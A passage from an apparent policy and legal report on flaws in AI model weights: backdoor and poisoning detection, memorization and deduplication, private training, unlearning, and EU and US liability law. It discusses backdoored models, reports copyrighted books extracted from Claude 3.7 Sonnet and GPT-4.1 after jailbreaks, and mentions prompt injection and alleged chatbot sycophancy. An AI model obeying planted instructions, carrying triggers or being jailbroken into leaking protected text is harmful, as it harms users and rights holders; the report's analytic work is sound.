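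Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the tester already knows what the backdoor does and only needs to find the theme that triggers it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Poisoning can also work without a trigger, for example by making a coding model write insecure code in general. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that searching for a trigger is then useless. Ordinary tests have a better chance of finding such a flaw, since it can appear in response to ordinary prompts.

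### What TrojAI found

The largest body of evidence on detection comes from TrojAI, a program started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. NIST and other testers prepared sets of clean and backdoored models, and competing teams submitted detectors to run on models the teams had not seen. The tasks progressed from image classification to language models.

The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but the oddities become hard to find in large networks. Trigger inversion works backward from the model to an input that makes it misbehave. This takes much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably more successful, especially as models grew.

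In a 2024 round on language models, the four best detectors separated clean from backdoored models perfectly. Every trigger in that round had to work more than 95 percent of the time. When the testers later tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied a lot, and the worst detector did about as well as random guessing. Weaker backdoors are not always harder to detect, since they had hardly reduced the detectors' scores in an earlier round on question answering. The results on the 12 models are still worrying, because an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time.

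The program also found "natural" trojans, which nobody had planted. For example, a model might learn that cows appear on grass and then rely on the grass to recognize them. An attacker can sometimes exploit such a shortcut in the same way as a planted trigger, and the shortcut can set off a detector in a clean model. That alarm may still be useful to a developer, but a court can't treat a trigger found in a model as proof that somebody tampered with it.

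Reese and colleagues are pessimistic about today's largest models and call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for them. They also consider complete removal unsolved, because a developer that trains away a backdoor can't be certain that nothing remains. The program did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters, so they base this pessimism more on the trend than on direct tests. A developer that finds a backdoor can always go back to an earlier version or retrain without the suspicious data, but this costs more for larger models.

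### Checking the data

Prevention takes much less effort for some kinds of data. Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures themselves. Some of the domain names expire before a download, and anyone can then buy them and put up different pictures. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, for $60.

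To test whether so little would be enough, the researchers simulated an attack on their own copy of the data. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent of the total, made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture 60 percent of the time. They also searched two of the collections for signs of an earlier attack and found none.

The remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The makers of the list publish a fingerprint for every picture, and the download program discards any picture that doesn't match its fingerprint. Carlini and colleagues added this check to the most popular download program, and six of the collections now publish fingerprints. But three collections that came out after the paper's first release did not publish them. Christey's point about old mistakes applies to the makers of those three, who could have read about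 the problem and the remedy.

The check completely prevents this kind of substitution, but it also rejects harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the originals. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably only been resized or recompressed, yet the check would discard them all. A developer that downloads the data soon after publication loses far fewer images.

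Wikipedia needs a different remedy because its text is supposed to change. The site publishes regular snapshots for download, and an attacker who makes a malicious edit just before a page is copied can get it into the snapshot before an editor removes it. The researchers estimate that this could have affected 6.5 percent of English articles. If Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day and then applied the editors' corrections, it would catch about 90 percent of the edits that editors eventually reverse, compared with 50 percent if it waited five minutes.

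Neither remedy works for a general crawl of the web, which is what language models mostly learn from. There is no trusted original to compare a page with, and no editor to correct it. A fingerprint also can't show that the original was clean. So neither remedy would have kept out Souly and colleagues' 250 documents if those had been on the web from the start.

### A manufacturing defect or someone else's crime

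A backdoored model departs from its intended design, so it seems to have a manufacturing defect. The developer meant to build a model that refuses harmful requests, but this one complies with them when the prompt contains a secret phrase. If so, it doesn't matter whether anybody could have found the backdoor, just as careful inspection doesn't excuse the maker of a toaster with a loose wire. All copies of the model share the backdoor, which is unusual for a manufacturing defect, but a bad batch of wire could also make a whole year's toasters defective.

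It is hard to say what the intended design of a set of weights is. If it is the behavior that the developer wanted, every successful jailbreak is a departure from it, and developers would be strictly liable for nearly everything. A narrower answer is that the design is the data, architecture and training procedure that the developer chose. If somebody replaced pictures after the developer had chosen a collection, the model learned from the wrong data and has a manufacturing defect. Published fingerprints would prove that the pictures had changed. But if the developer decided to train on whatever a web crawl brought in, and that included 250 poisoned documents, the training followed the design. The plaintiff then has to challenge the design itself and propose a reasonable alternative design, such as better filtering.

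The other reading focuses on the criminal who planted the backdoor. Courts have been reluctant to blame manufacturers for malicious tampering, as with the poisoned Tylenol capsules, but that reluctance makes most sense when the tampering happens after the product leaves the factory. A backdoor is already in the model when the developer releases it, like the NotPetya malware in Linkos Group's accounting software. Under negligence law, a court would ask whether the developer could have foreseen the attack and what a careful developer would have checked. Such attacks have been easy to foresee since at least 2023, so the dispute would mostly be about what the developer should have checked.

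Strict liability seems right for swapped data, because the check is easy and the developer controls the process. It is harder to justify for a backdoor that no test could have found, though it might still lead developers to choose their suppliers more carefully and make them contractually liable for hidden backdoors.

Even if the law holds developers liable without proof of fault, an injured person must first show that there was a backdoor, which may be nearly impossible if it is well hidden. Suppose the bank discovers that the model approved one fraudulent application. The supplier can answer that all classifiers make mistakes and that this was an ordinary adversarial example.

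### Scoring the two kinds of check

The NCSC has not scored either remedy, so these scores are this report's own. The score for the integrity check applies to a published list of files with their fingerprints, and the score for the weight scan applies to a language model.

| Criterion | Integrity check | Weight scan | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 2 | Comparing fingerprints is almost free; a scan needs no training, but people must investigate the alarms |
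| Knowledge | 2 | 3 | The fingerprint method has been public since 2023, though some makers of collections ignored it; practical scanners for language models are new |
| Feasibility | 1 | 2 | The check reliably catches altered files; a scan finds many fixed triggers and misses subtler ones |
| Total | 4 (easy) | 7 (hard) | |

The integrity check should score a 2 or even a 3 on cost for an old collection in which most of the files have changed, and that would make the check medium. A general web crawl has no trusted fingerprints, so there is no check to score.

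Under the NCSC's method, a backdoor that entered through swapped files would be unforgivable if the developer had the files' fingerprints but did not check them. It would also meet all four conditions for avoidability, because the problem was known, the remedy worked, the check would have caught the change, and the developer chose to skip it. Requiring every developer to scan for backdoors is harder to justify. But a developer that builds its product on a stranger's model from a public website has the files and can scan them, so it would have trouble explaining why it didn't if the model turned out to contain a simple trigger phrase. A backdoor triggered by a theme and planted through a few hundred ordinary-looking web pages would probably get past every check a careful developer could run in 2026.

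## Memorized training data: does ordinary care prevent it?

A model can learn something harmful from training data that nobody has tampered with. Language models store some passages so well that they can repeat them, which researchers call memorization. These passages may include a stranger's phone number or part of a copyrighted novel. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 passages of training text from ChatGPT for about $200, and some contained personal details.

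A leaked phone number fits this report's definition of a vulnerability, because whoever gets it has violated an implicit policy of confidentiality. Reciting a memorized song is also a flaw, but usually a matter for copyright law rather than security. The two flaws have the same technical causes, so the same precautions help against both.

### Giving the model the start of a passage

The usual test gives a model the beginning of a training passage and checks whether it produces the rest. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a passage s as extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contain a string p of k tokens followed directly by s, and the model produces exactly s when it is given p and always chooses the most probable next token. If the data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", the tester supplies the first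 four words and checks whether the model produces the number. In the main experiments, s was 50 tokens long, or about 25 words.

A model might also complete a passage by guessing, as anyone could with "1, 2, 3, 4". To allow for this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older model trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of the passages, while a model of similar size that had trained on them completed 40 percent. The 40 percent figure comes from a sample with far more repeated text than usual. Carlini and colleagues estimated from a random sample that at least 1 percent of the training data could be extracted from a model with 6 billion parameters.

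The result depends heavily on how much of the passage the tester supplies. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33 percent of the repetition-heavy sample when given 50 tokens of context, and 65 percent when given 450. An attacker who wants a stranger's phone number seldom has the 450 tokens that come before it, but the developer has the training data. With backdoors, the attacker has the advantage, because the attacker knows the trigger and the developer has to guess it. Testing all 800 gigabytes of the training data would have taken a single chip more than 30 years, but testing a sample of 50,000 passages took a few hours. So a developer can easily estimate before release how much a model has memorized, but can't identify every memorized passage.

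### Ten copies of one passage

Most of the evidence on causes dates from 2021 and 2022 and comes from models with 6 billion parameters or fewer, which were small even then compared with the largest models. Carlini and colleagues found that memorization increases with model size, prompt length and the number of times a passage appears in the training data. In their sample, which was weighted toward repeated passages, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages completed by 19 percentage points. *Shared Path* (2025), a study of multilingual models, found similar effects of prompt length and model size, although the largest model in one family memorized less than a smaller one.

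Repetition is the cause that a developer can most easily do something about. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, let models write freely and counted how often training passages turned up in the output. A passage that appeared ten times in the training data turned up about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. If the relationship were proportional, it would have turned up only ten times as often. The figures suggest a rough rule for small numbers of copies:

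rate of reproduction ∝ (number of copies)³

Suppose a page with someone's phone number appears once in the training data, and the model reproduces the number in one of every billion answers. A service that gives a million answers a day would leak it about once every three years. With ten copies of the page, the service would leak it about once a day. Removing nine of the copies would cut the rate by a factor of 1,000. If a carelessly built tool removed only five, the rate would fall by a factor of 8.

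Training on the same data for longer has a similar but weaker effect. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes through the data roughly tripled the number of passages the model reproduced, regardless of how many copies of a passage the data contained.

Web text is highly repetitive. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Katherine Lee and colleagues found a 61-word sentence that appeared more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. C4's makers had already removed some duplicates, but quotations, advertisements and legal notices recur on pages that are otherwise different. When Lee and colleagues also removed repeated passages, models trained on the remaining text copied it about a tenth as often. These models also needed fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy, which may offset the work of removing the duplicates.

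In two other measurements on C4, removing duplicates also reduced memorization, but by different amounts. Kandpal and colleagues generated a million samples from each of two models with 1.5 billion parameters, and the one trained without duplicates emitted about a twentieth as much training text. Carlini and colleagues used prompts from the training data, which is a harder test. Among passages that appeared fewer than 35 times in the original collection, the share memorized fell from 3.6 to 1.2 percent.

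Removing duplicates did not help with passages repeated more than about 100 times, and those repeated at least 408 times were still especially easy to extract. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the tool missed near copies, such as the same notice with a different date. Missing them matters because a passage with hundreds of near copies is the kind a model learns best.

Carlini and colleagues also tested OPT, a family of models whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data and chosen somewhat different data. A 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorized less of the test collection than a 125-million-parameter model from another family. Careful preparation may explain this, but so may the difference in data, and they could not tell which.

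### Feldman's argument about rare cases

Some memorization may be the price of accuracy. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Vitaly Feldman gave a mathematical argument for this, which concerns classifiers:

1. Real data contain a few common kinds of case and a great many rare ones. Among photographs of birds, for instance, there are many sparrows but also thousands of odd combinations of species, angle and light.
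2. In any training set, many of the rare kinds therefore appear exactly once.
3. From a single example, the training program cannot tell whether it has seen a rare kind that will come up again or a freak that never will.
4. Rare kinds together make up a sizable share of future cases, so the most accurate policy is to learn the label of every one-off example, including the freaks.

Feldman proved that a classifier that doesn't do this pays for it:

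error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (number of one-off training examples it gets wrong)

Here τ is the average share of future cases that belong to any one kind with a single training example. Suppose there are 100,000 training pictures, 20,000 of them are the only example of their kind, and τ is 1 in 200,000. A classifier that gets all 20,000 wrong has an error rate at least 10 percentage points higher than necessary. If the data had few rare kinds, τ would be much smaller, and so would the added error.

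The argument is a good reason to expect models to memorize some training data, but Feldman defines memorization narrowly. Under this definition, a classifier memorizes an example if it gets the label right only because that example was in the training set, even if it can't reproduce the picture. In 2021 Gavin Brown, Feldman and others constructed tasks on which any sufficiently accurate model must encode nearly everything about many of its training examples, including irrelevant details. Nobody has shown that ordinary language is such a task. To give a minor poet's year of birth, a chatbot must store the fact, but not necessarily the sentence it came from.

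The argument also does not justify keeping duplicates, because it concerns examples that appear once. The measurements above show that verbatim copying comes mostly from passages that appear many times. A developer that left ten copies of a page in the training data could not claim that accuracy required them.

### Training with a privacy guarantee

For a passage that appears once, the strongest protection is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one example can affect the trained model. Take two training sets D and D′ that differ in a single example, and any set S of possible models. A training method M is differentially private if

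Pr[ M(D) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[ M(D′) ∈ S ] + δ

In this formula, ε is the privacy budget and is unrelated to the limit on adversarial alterations. A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for the guarantee to fail. If both are zero, no example affects the model, so the model learns nothing.

The usual method changes the training step described at the start of this report:

1. The program works out how each training example on its own would change the weights.
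2. It scales down any change above a fixed size, so that no example has much influence.
3. It adds up the changes, then adds enough random noise to hide the contribution of any one example.
4. It updates the weights with the noisy total.

The noise makes learning slower and less exact. Larger batches of examples dilute it but require more computing power.

Google used such a method to train *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with 1 billion parameters, on the same mixture of data as its Gemma 2 models. It was the largest privately trained model with public weights at the time. Some developers had applied differential privacy only to a later round of training. Google warned that this can create "a false sense of security" because the original training data remain exposed.

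VaultGemma's privacy budget is ε ≤ 2, with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since e² ≈ 7.4, a given result is at most about 7.4 times as likely with a particular sequence in the training data as without it. Someone who thought the sequence had a 1 percent chance of being in the data could raise that estimate to at most about 7 percent by studying the model. Google also ran the ordinary test, which gives the model 50 tokens from the training data and checks whether it produces the next 50, and detected no memorization.

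VaultGemma lost so much capability that Google likened it to ordinary models from about five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it answered about 11 percent correctly, while Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, answered about 40 percent correctly. This is roughly what we would expect from Feldman's argument, since trivia consists largely of facts that rarely come up.

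The guarantee also covers only one sequence at a time. If the same phone number appears in ten sequences, the factor e² becomes e²⁰, or about 485 million, which gives no meaningful protection. So even a developer that trains with differential privacy has to remove duplicates first.

### Whole books in current models

Few developers train this way, and larger models have turned out to memorize much more than isolated passages. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested models with public weights on books, many of them under copyright. They didn't have to generate any text, because multiplying the probabilities that a model gives to 50 successive tokens shows how likely it is to produce that 50-token excerpt:

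P(excerpt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

For that product to reach 50 percent, the model must give the right token an average probability of about 98.6 percent across fifty tokens in a row. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B met this standard for 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book. An earlier Meta model of similar size, Llama 1 65B, met it for only 4.4 percent. Cooper and colleagues also found that even the largest models had not memorized most of the books.

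The weights have plenty of room for this. John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that language models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They worked with much smaller models, but at that rate 70 billion parameters could hold about 31 gigabytes, enough for some 70,000 novels of that length if the model stored nothing else. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 60,000 gigabytes of text, so it can have stored only a tiny fraction of that text. What it stores presumably depends heavily on repetition. The training data probably contained the full text of the Harry Potter book several times over, because scattered quotations of its famous lines would not easily account for two fifths of it.

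When companies offer models as a service, the result also depends on the filters around them. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes attempts to get four such models to continue a book from its opening. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied directly, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so only after a jailbreak. The table gives the share of the first Harry Potter book recovered in long, nearly exact stretches.

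| Model | Jailbreak needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% |

The researchers used the settings that extracted the most text from each model, so these figures are not a fair ranking. Extraction also failed for some books. All four models date from the first half of 2025, and newer products may do better or worse. GPT-4.1 refused to continue, so its figure doesn't show how much of the book is in its weights. Claude's safeguards stopped a plain request, but anyone who got past them could extract nearly the whole book.

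A filter that compares a model's answers with known texts can block exact copies. But Daphne Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2022 that such filters let through slightly altered copies, which can reveal a phone number or a plot just as well.

### Removing what a model has memorized

A developer that discovers a memorized passage after release can try machine unlearning, which means changing a finished model so that it no longer knows something. The simplest method reverses the training step for the passages that the model should forget:

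new weight = old weight + η × (∂loss/∂weight)

With the plus sign, each step makes the passage less probable. The developer alternates these steps with ordinary training on other text, because otherwise the model would soon lose its other abilities.

After unlearning, the model usually fails direct questions about the removed material, but much of that material seems to stay in the weights. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2024 by storing the weights less precisely, as many people do to run a model on a cheaper computer. Before rounding, models treated with unlearning methods that protect their other abilities still had 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to lose. After the researchers rounded each weight to one of 16 values, the models had 83 percent. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that they often rounded to the same values as the original weights did.

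Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They trained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on other removed facts that could not be inferred from the first. The models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy on the facts tested. A customer who adapts an open model could bring back removed material in either way, possibly by accident.

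Retraining without the passage removes it, but for a large model that means paying for the whole training run again. The NCSC warns that retrofitting a remedy costs far more than building it in from the start, and that is especially true here. Removing nine copies of a page before training is a minor part of preparing the data, but no one yet has a cheap and reliable way to do the equivalent afterwards.

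### Do weights contain copies?

Two courts considered in November 2025 whether the weights of a model can contain a copy of a work, and they gave opposite answers.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT had reproduced them, sometimes exactly and sometimes with small changes, in response to simple requests such as one for the chorus of "Atemlos". The court held that the lyrics were physically fixed in the model because it could reproduce them (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). The court accepted a comparison of the output with the original as sufficient proof, even though it didn't know exactly what the training data contained. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT merely strings together the most likely words and does not always give the same answer, but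 the court was unconvinced.

European law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court applied this exception to gathering the training data and converting it to machine-readable text, but not to the copies that training leaves in the model. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, but said that responsibility could shift to a user who deliberately provokes an infringing answer.

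Getty Images sued Stability AI, whose Stable Diffusion model generates pictures, in London. Getty dropped its claims about copying during training after the evidence at trial went badly for it, but still claimed that Stability had brought an "infringing copy", the model itself, into the country. Judge Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, but it still had to be a copy. She found that the weights "are purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training, in a passage quoted by IRIS, a European legal newsletter.

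The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The London parties agreed that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store Getty's pictures, so Smith never had to weigh evidence of memorization. GEMA's whole case consisted of such evidence. Similar evidence exists for image models. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got Stable Diffusion to produce near copies of about a hundred training pictures, after testing the 350,000 that appeared most often in its data. If a London claimant could show this for its own pictures, Smith's reasoning would not obviously rule out a different result.

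Neither ruling is final. *GEMA v. OpenAI*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the German case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. In the High Court of Justice's December 2025 decision in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on a point of law she called "both novel and important". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the hearing was scheduled for 2026.

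The Munich court repeated its view in July 2026, when GEMA won a second case there, against the music generator Suno, according to n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026). The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording. Such files keep only an approximation of the original, but everyone still regards them as copies. The comparison fits the songs that a model can reproduce, but it would be misleading for the vast majority of training data, which no known test can recover. An adviser to the EU's highest court has also suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from Gemini, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. That opinion concerns the product's output, so it does not settle what the weights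 contain.

The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics both in its answers and in the model. A filter could keep them out of the answers, but removing them from the model would require changing the weights. If unlearning only hides the lyrics, OpenAI might have to retrain or withdraw the model. Liability for copyright infringement also generally doesn't depend on whether the copier was careful, so removing duplicates from the training data would make infringement less likely but wouldn't be a defense to it.

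### Scoring deduplication and private training

The NCSC has not scored either measure, so these scores are this report's own. They apply to a developer about to train a language model.

| Criterion | Deduplication | Private training | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 3 | Removing duplicates can shorten training; private training takes more computing power and produces a much weaker model |
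| Knowledge | 1 | 3 | Tools for deduplication have been public since 2021; few developers have ever trained a language model privately |
| Feasibility | 2 | 3 | Deduplication catches exact copies but misses many near copies; private training has not matched ordinary models |
| Total | 4 (easy) | 9 (hard) | |

Under the NCSC's method, a leak is unforgivable if it comes from a page that appears word for word ten times in the training data. Such a leak also meets all four conditions for an avoidable vulnerability. Researchers had described the problem by 2021, the remedy greatly reduces the leak rate, the developer can test for leaks with its own data, and the developer chose that data. This flaw in the weights is therefore good evidence that the development process was careless.

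A phone number that appears only once in the training data is a harder case. Carlini and colleagues found that their models rarely memorized text that appeared once, but they expected much larger models to memorize text repeated only a handful of times. Private training would protect the number, but hardly any court would require the maker of a general chatbot to accept VaultGemma's loss of ability for that protection. A court could reasonably require more of a hospital that trains a small model on patients' records and lets outsiders use it. Those records are far more sensitive than most web pages, and a model that only sorts referral letters doesn't need to know trivia.

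Famous books are an intermediate case. Deduplication removes extra copies of the full text but misses many of the excerpts in reviews and on fan sites. However, a developer knows the titles of the most copied novels and can search its training data for them before training, then license or remove them. A model may have learned a line from Harry Potter from any of many sources, but if it can recite most of the book, the developer probably either didn't search for it or found it and left it in.

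## What courts and legislatures treat as a defect in a model

The Munich judges had to decide what OpenAI's weights contain, because a copyright claim depends on whether a copy exists. Courts rarely need to do this in injury claims, because they can usually judge a chatbot or a face lock by looking at the whole product, or at what the developer did before releasing it. Legal rules therefore differ in whether they apply to the weights, the system around them or the developer's conduct, and some flaws fall under one rule but not another.

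### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and covers products that companies put on the market or into service after December 8, 2026. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

Software now counts as a product under the directive. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), a recital, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the directive, states that the developer of an AI system should count as its manufacturer. The directive does not mention weights. The same recital excludes mere information, such as the contents of an e-book or bare source code, and a developer might argue that a weights file is also only information. That argument looks weak once the weights are running inside a product. A component can be intangible,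 and the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the product. A company that trains a model for somebody else's medical app could therefore have to pay for harm caused by a defect in its weights.

A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, any ability to keep learning after release, and cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety. Claimants do not have to propose a reasonable alternative design, though they usually must in the United States. But a product is not defective merely because a better one is on the market, so CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek's models with their US rivals would not be enough by itself to establish a defect. A claimant would also have to argue that people were entitled to expect the rivals' level of resistance,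 which seems plausible given how wide the gap was.

If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must also consider any failure to serve that purpose. This rule covers an antivirus model like Cylance's and probably a face lock, but not a program that sorts holiday photos.

Under the directive, people can recover only for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data they do not use for work. A family therefore has a claim if a prompt injection makes an assistant delete its photographs, but a company has no claim if the assistant deletes its accounts. If a model leaks a phone number it memorized, the number is neither destroyed nor corrupted, so its owner would have to rely on privacy law unless the leak led to one of the listed harms.

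Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. This exemption could cover a hobbyist who posts weights, but it might not cover a company that gives its weights away to attract customers, because supplying something in the course of business can be commercial even when it is free.

### Flaws that people know about but cannot fix

Under the development risk defense, a developer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The defense would suit a bank's supplier or a developer whose model has a backdoor of the kind that Goldwasser and colleagues proved no efficient test could find. A developer that never looked for defects could not rely on its own ignorance, because the defense depends on what anyone could have known.

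The defense depends on whether a defect could have been discovered. Researchers have long known about adversarial examples and prompt injection, so a developer could not use the defense for either, even though neither has a complete remedy. The directive also has no general exception for unavoidably unsafe products like the one in US law. A developer who argues that a flaw is inherent in the method therefore has to argue that it is not a defect as the directive defines one, because perhaps nobody is entitled to expect a model without a flaw that everyone knows all models have. That argument may work for a chatbot with clear warnings, but it is less convincing for an assistant whose maker advertises it as safe to use unsupervised with one's email, because courts also consider how a company presents its product.

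For an ordinary product, only knowledge that existed when it went on sale counts. If the manufacturer still controls the product, which includes being able to send it updates, later knowledge counts too. This puts developers that host their own models at a disadvantage, because they keep that control. In Christey's format string example, a developer that made the mistake in 2001 and was still updating the product in 2007 could no longer claim ignorance. A developer can also be liable for failing to supply an update that safety required.

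### Presumptions, and the state of national law

The directive shifts some of the difficulty of proof onto developers. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Courts must presume a defect in any of three situations:

1. The developer fails to disclose that evidence.
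2. The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement that exists to prevent this kind of harm.
3. An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

Courts must also presume any defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely but has excessive difficulty proving, especially for technical or scientific reasons. The developer can rebut all these presumptions.

The last presumption seems well suited to neural networks. Nobody can identify the faulty weights, but a claimant may be able to show that a defect is likely, for instance because the model failed the same way in repeated tests. Without such a rule, technical complexity can defeat a claim. In a 2012 South Carolina case, a family sued over a baby monitor whose alarm software had allegedly failed before their child died. Musser recounts that they lost because they lacked adequate expert testimony on "complex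 issues of computer science", although the court accepted that a better-supported claim of defective design would have been appropriate.

But a presumption does not help with every kind of doubt. If a safer model would have prevented only one failure in four, the claimant's difficulty is that the failure would probably have happened anyway, not that the science is hard to prove.

A directive binds governments, and people generally cannot rely on it against a company until their country has written it into national law. Countries have until December 9, 2026 to do so. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law-firm client alert, reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August. Twelve countries had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made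 no known public progress.

National laws will also differ. Countries may opt out of the development risk defense, and Finland will continue to exclude it. A developer whose model has an undetectable backdoor could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany. Finland and Sweden have also drafted a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", which Reed Smith suspects may conflict with the directive.

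### Known exploitable vulnerabilities

Two other European laws regulate products before they cause harm. The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on hardware and software security, is due to ban the sale of products with "known exploitable vulnerabilities" from December 11, 2027, when most of its other duties also start. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting.

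The act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, which does not exclude weights. Read literally, the ban would keep nearly every product with a language model in it off the market, because prompt injection is known to work at least sometimes. Spring and colleagues ran into the same problem when they imagined a CVE record for every trained model. Regulators will probably avoid this result, since manufacturers apply the ban on the basis of a risk assessment. A workable reading would treat susceptibility to a particular attack that succeeds reliably as a known exploitable vulnerability, but not the general fact that models can be fooled.

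Even on that reading, the ban covers any known vulnerability that attackers can use under practical conditions, whether or not anyone has an affordable remedy, so it differs from a test of avoidability. A developer that discovers such a vulnerability shortly before release may have to delay the product or remove the model's access to whatever the attacker wants. The act also mostly leaves out services that run entirely in the cloud, so a chatbot on a website may not be covered by rules that apply to the same model inside a phone app.

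Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating weights directly. It requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must take measures "where appropriate" against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article would clearly cover David C's example of a job application with a hidden instruction to approve the candidate.

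A developer can meet Article 15 of the EU AI Act without changing any weights, because the required measures include detecting and responding to attacks. The article mentions flaws in models, but its requirements apply to the system as a whole. It was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety rules.

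Both laws could determine the outcome of private lawsuits. Under the directive, a product is presumed defective if a claimant shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement, but only once that requirement applies to the product. The outcome may then depend more on how strictly "appropriate" is interpreted than on anything in the directive itself.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

The United States has no comparable statute. Product liability there is mostly state case law, and Musser notes that courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

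The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. The alleged defects included failing to check users' ages and giving users no way to exclude indecent content. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway decided only that the claims could proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court decided whether the app was defective.

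Conway's distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check, which is ordinary software, but harder to apply to weights, because they produce mostly words. A plaintiff who objects to one sentence is objecting to an expression, but a model's tendency to agree with nearly everything a suicidal person writes looks more like a property of the product. Conway did not have to decide how to classify such a tendency.

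*Raine v. OpenAI*, the case about Adam Raine's death, may force the question. In San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy joined it with eleven other suits in February, over the objections of Raine's father. The lawyers who asked for this described several features that the plaintiffs consider defective. They do not sort the features by where they sit in the product, but most can be placed fairly easily:

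| Feature that plaintiffs call defective | Where it mostly sits |
|---|---|
| A persistent memory that stores intimate details | System: software saves notes and retrieves them |
| Humanlike mannerisms that convey empathy | Weights, along with the developer's standing instructions |
| Heightened sycophancy | Weights, along with the standing instructions |
| Pressing users to continue the conversation | Weights or standing instructions |
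| Availability around the clock | The service as a whole |

The memory feature has an obvious alternative, which is to leave it out. Sycophancy is a matter of degree, and an expert would have to measure it. Because OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update, plaintiffs can compare that update with the earlier version, but this helps them only with harm that the earlier version would not also have caused. The plaintiffs also complain of inadequate testing, missing guardrails and a failure to warn, so they are challenging the weights, the system and OpenAI's conduct in the same suits.

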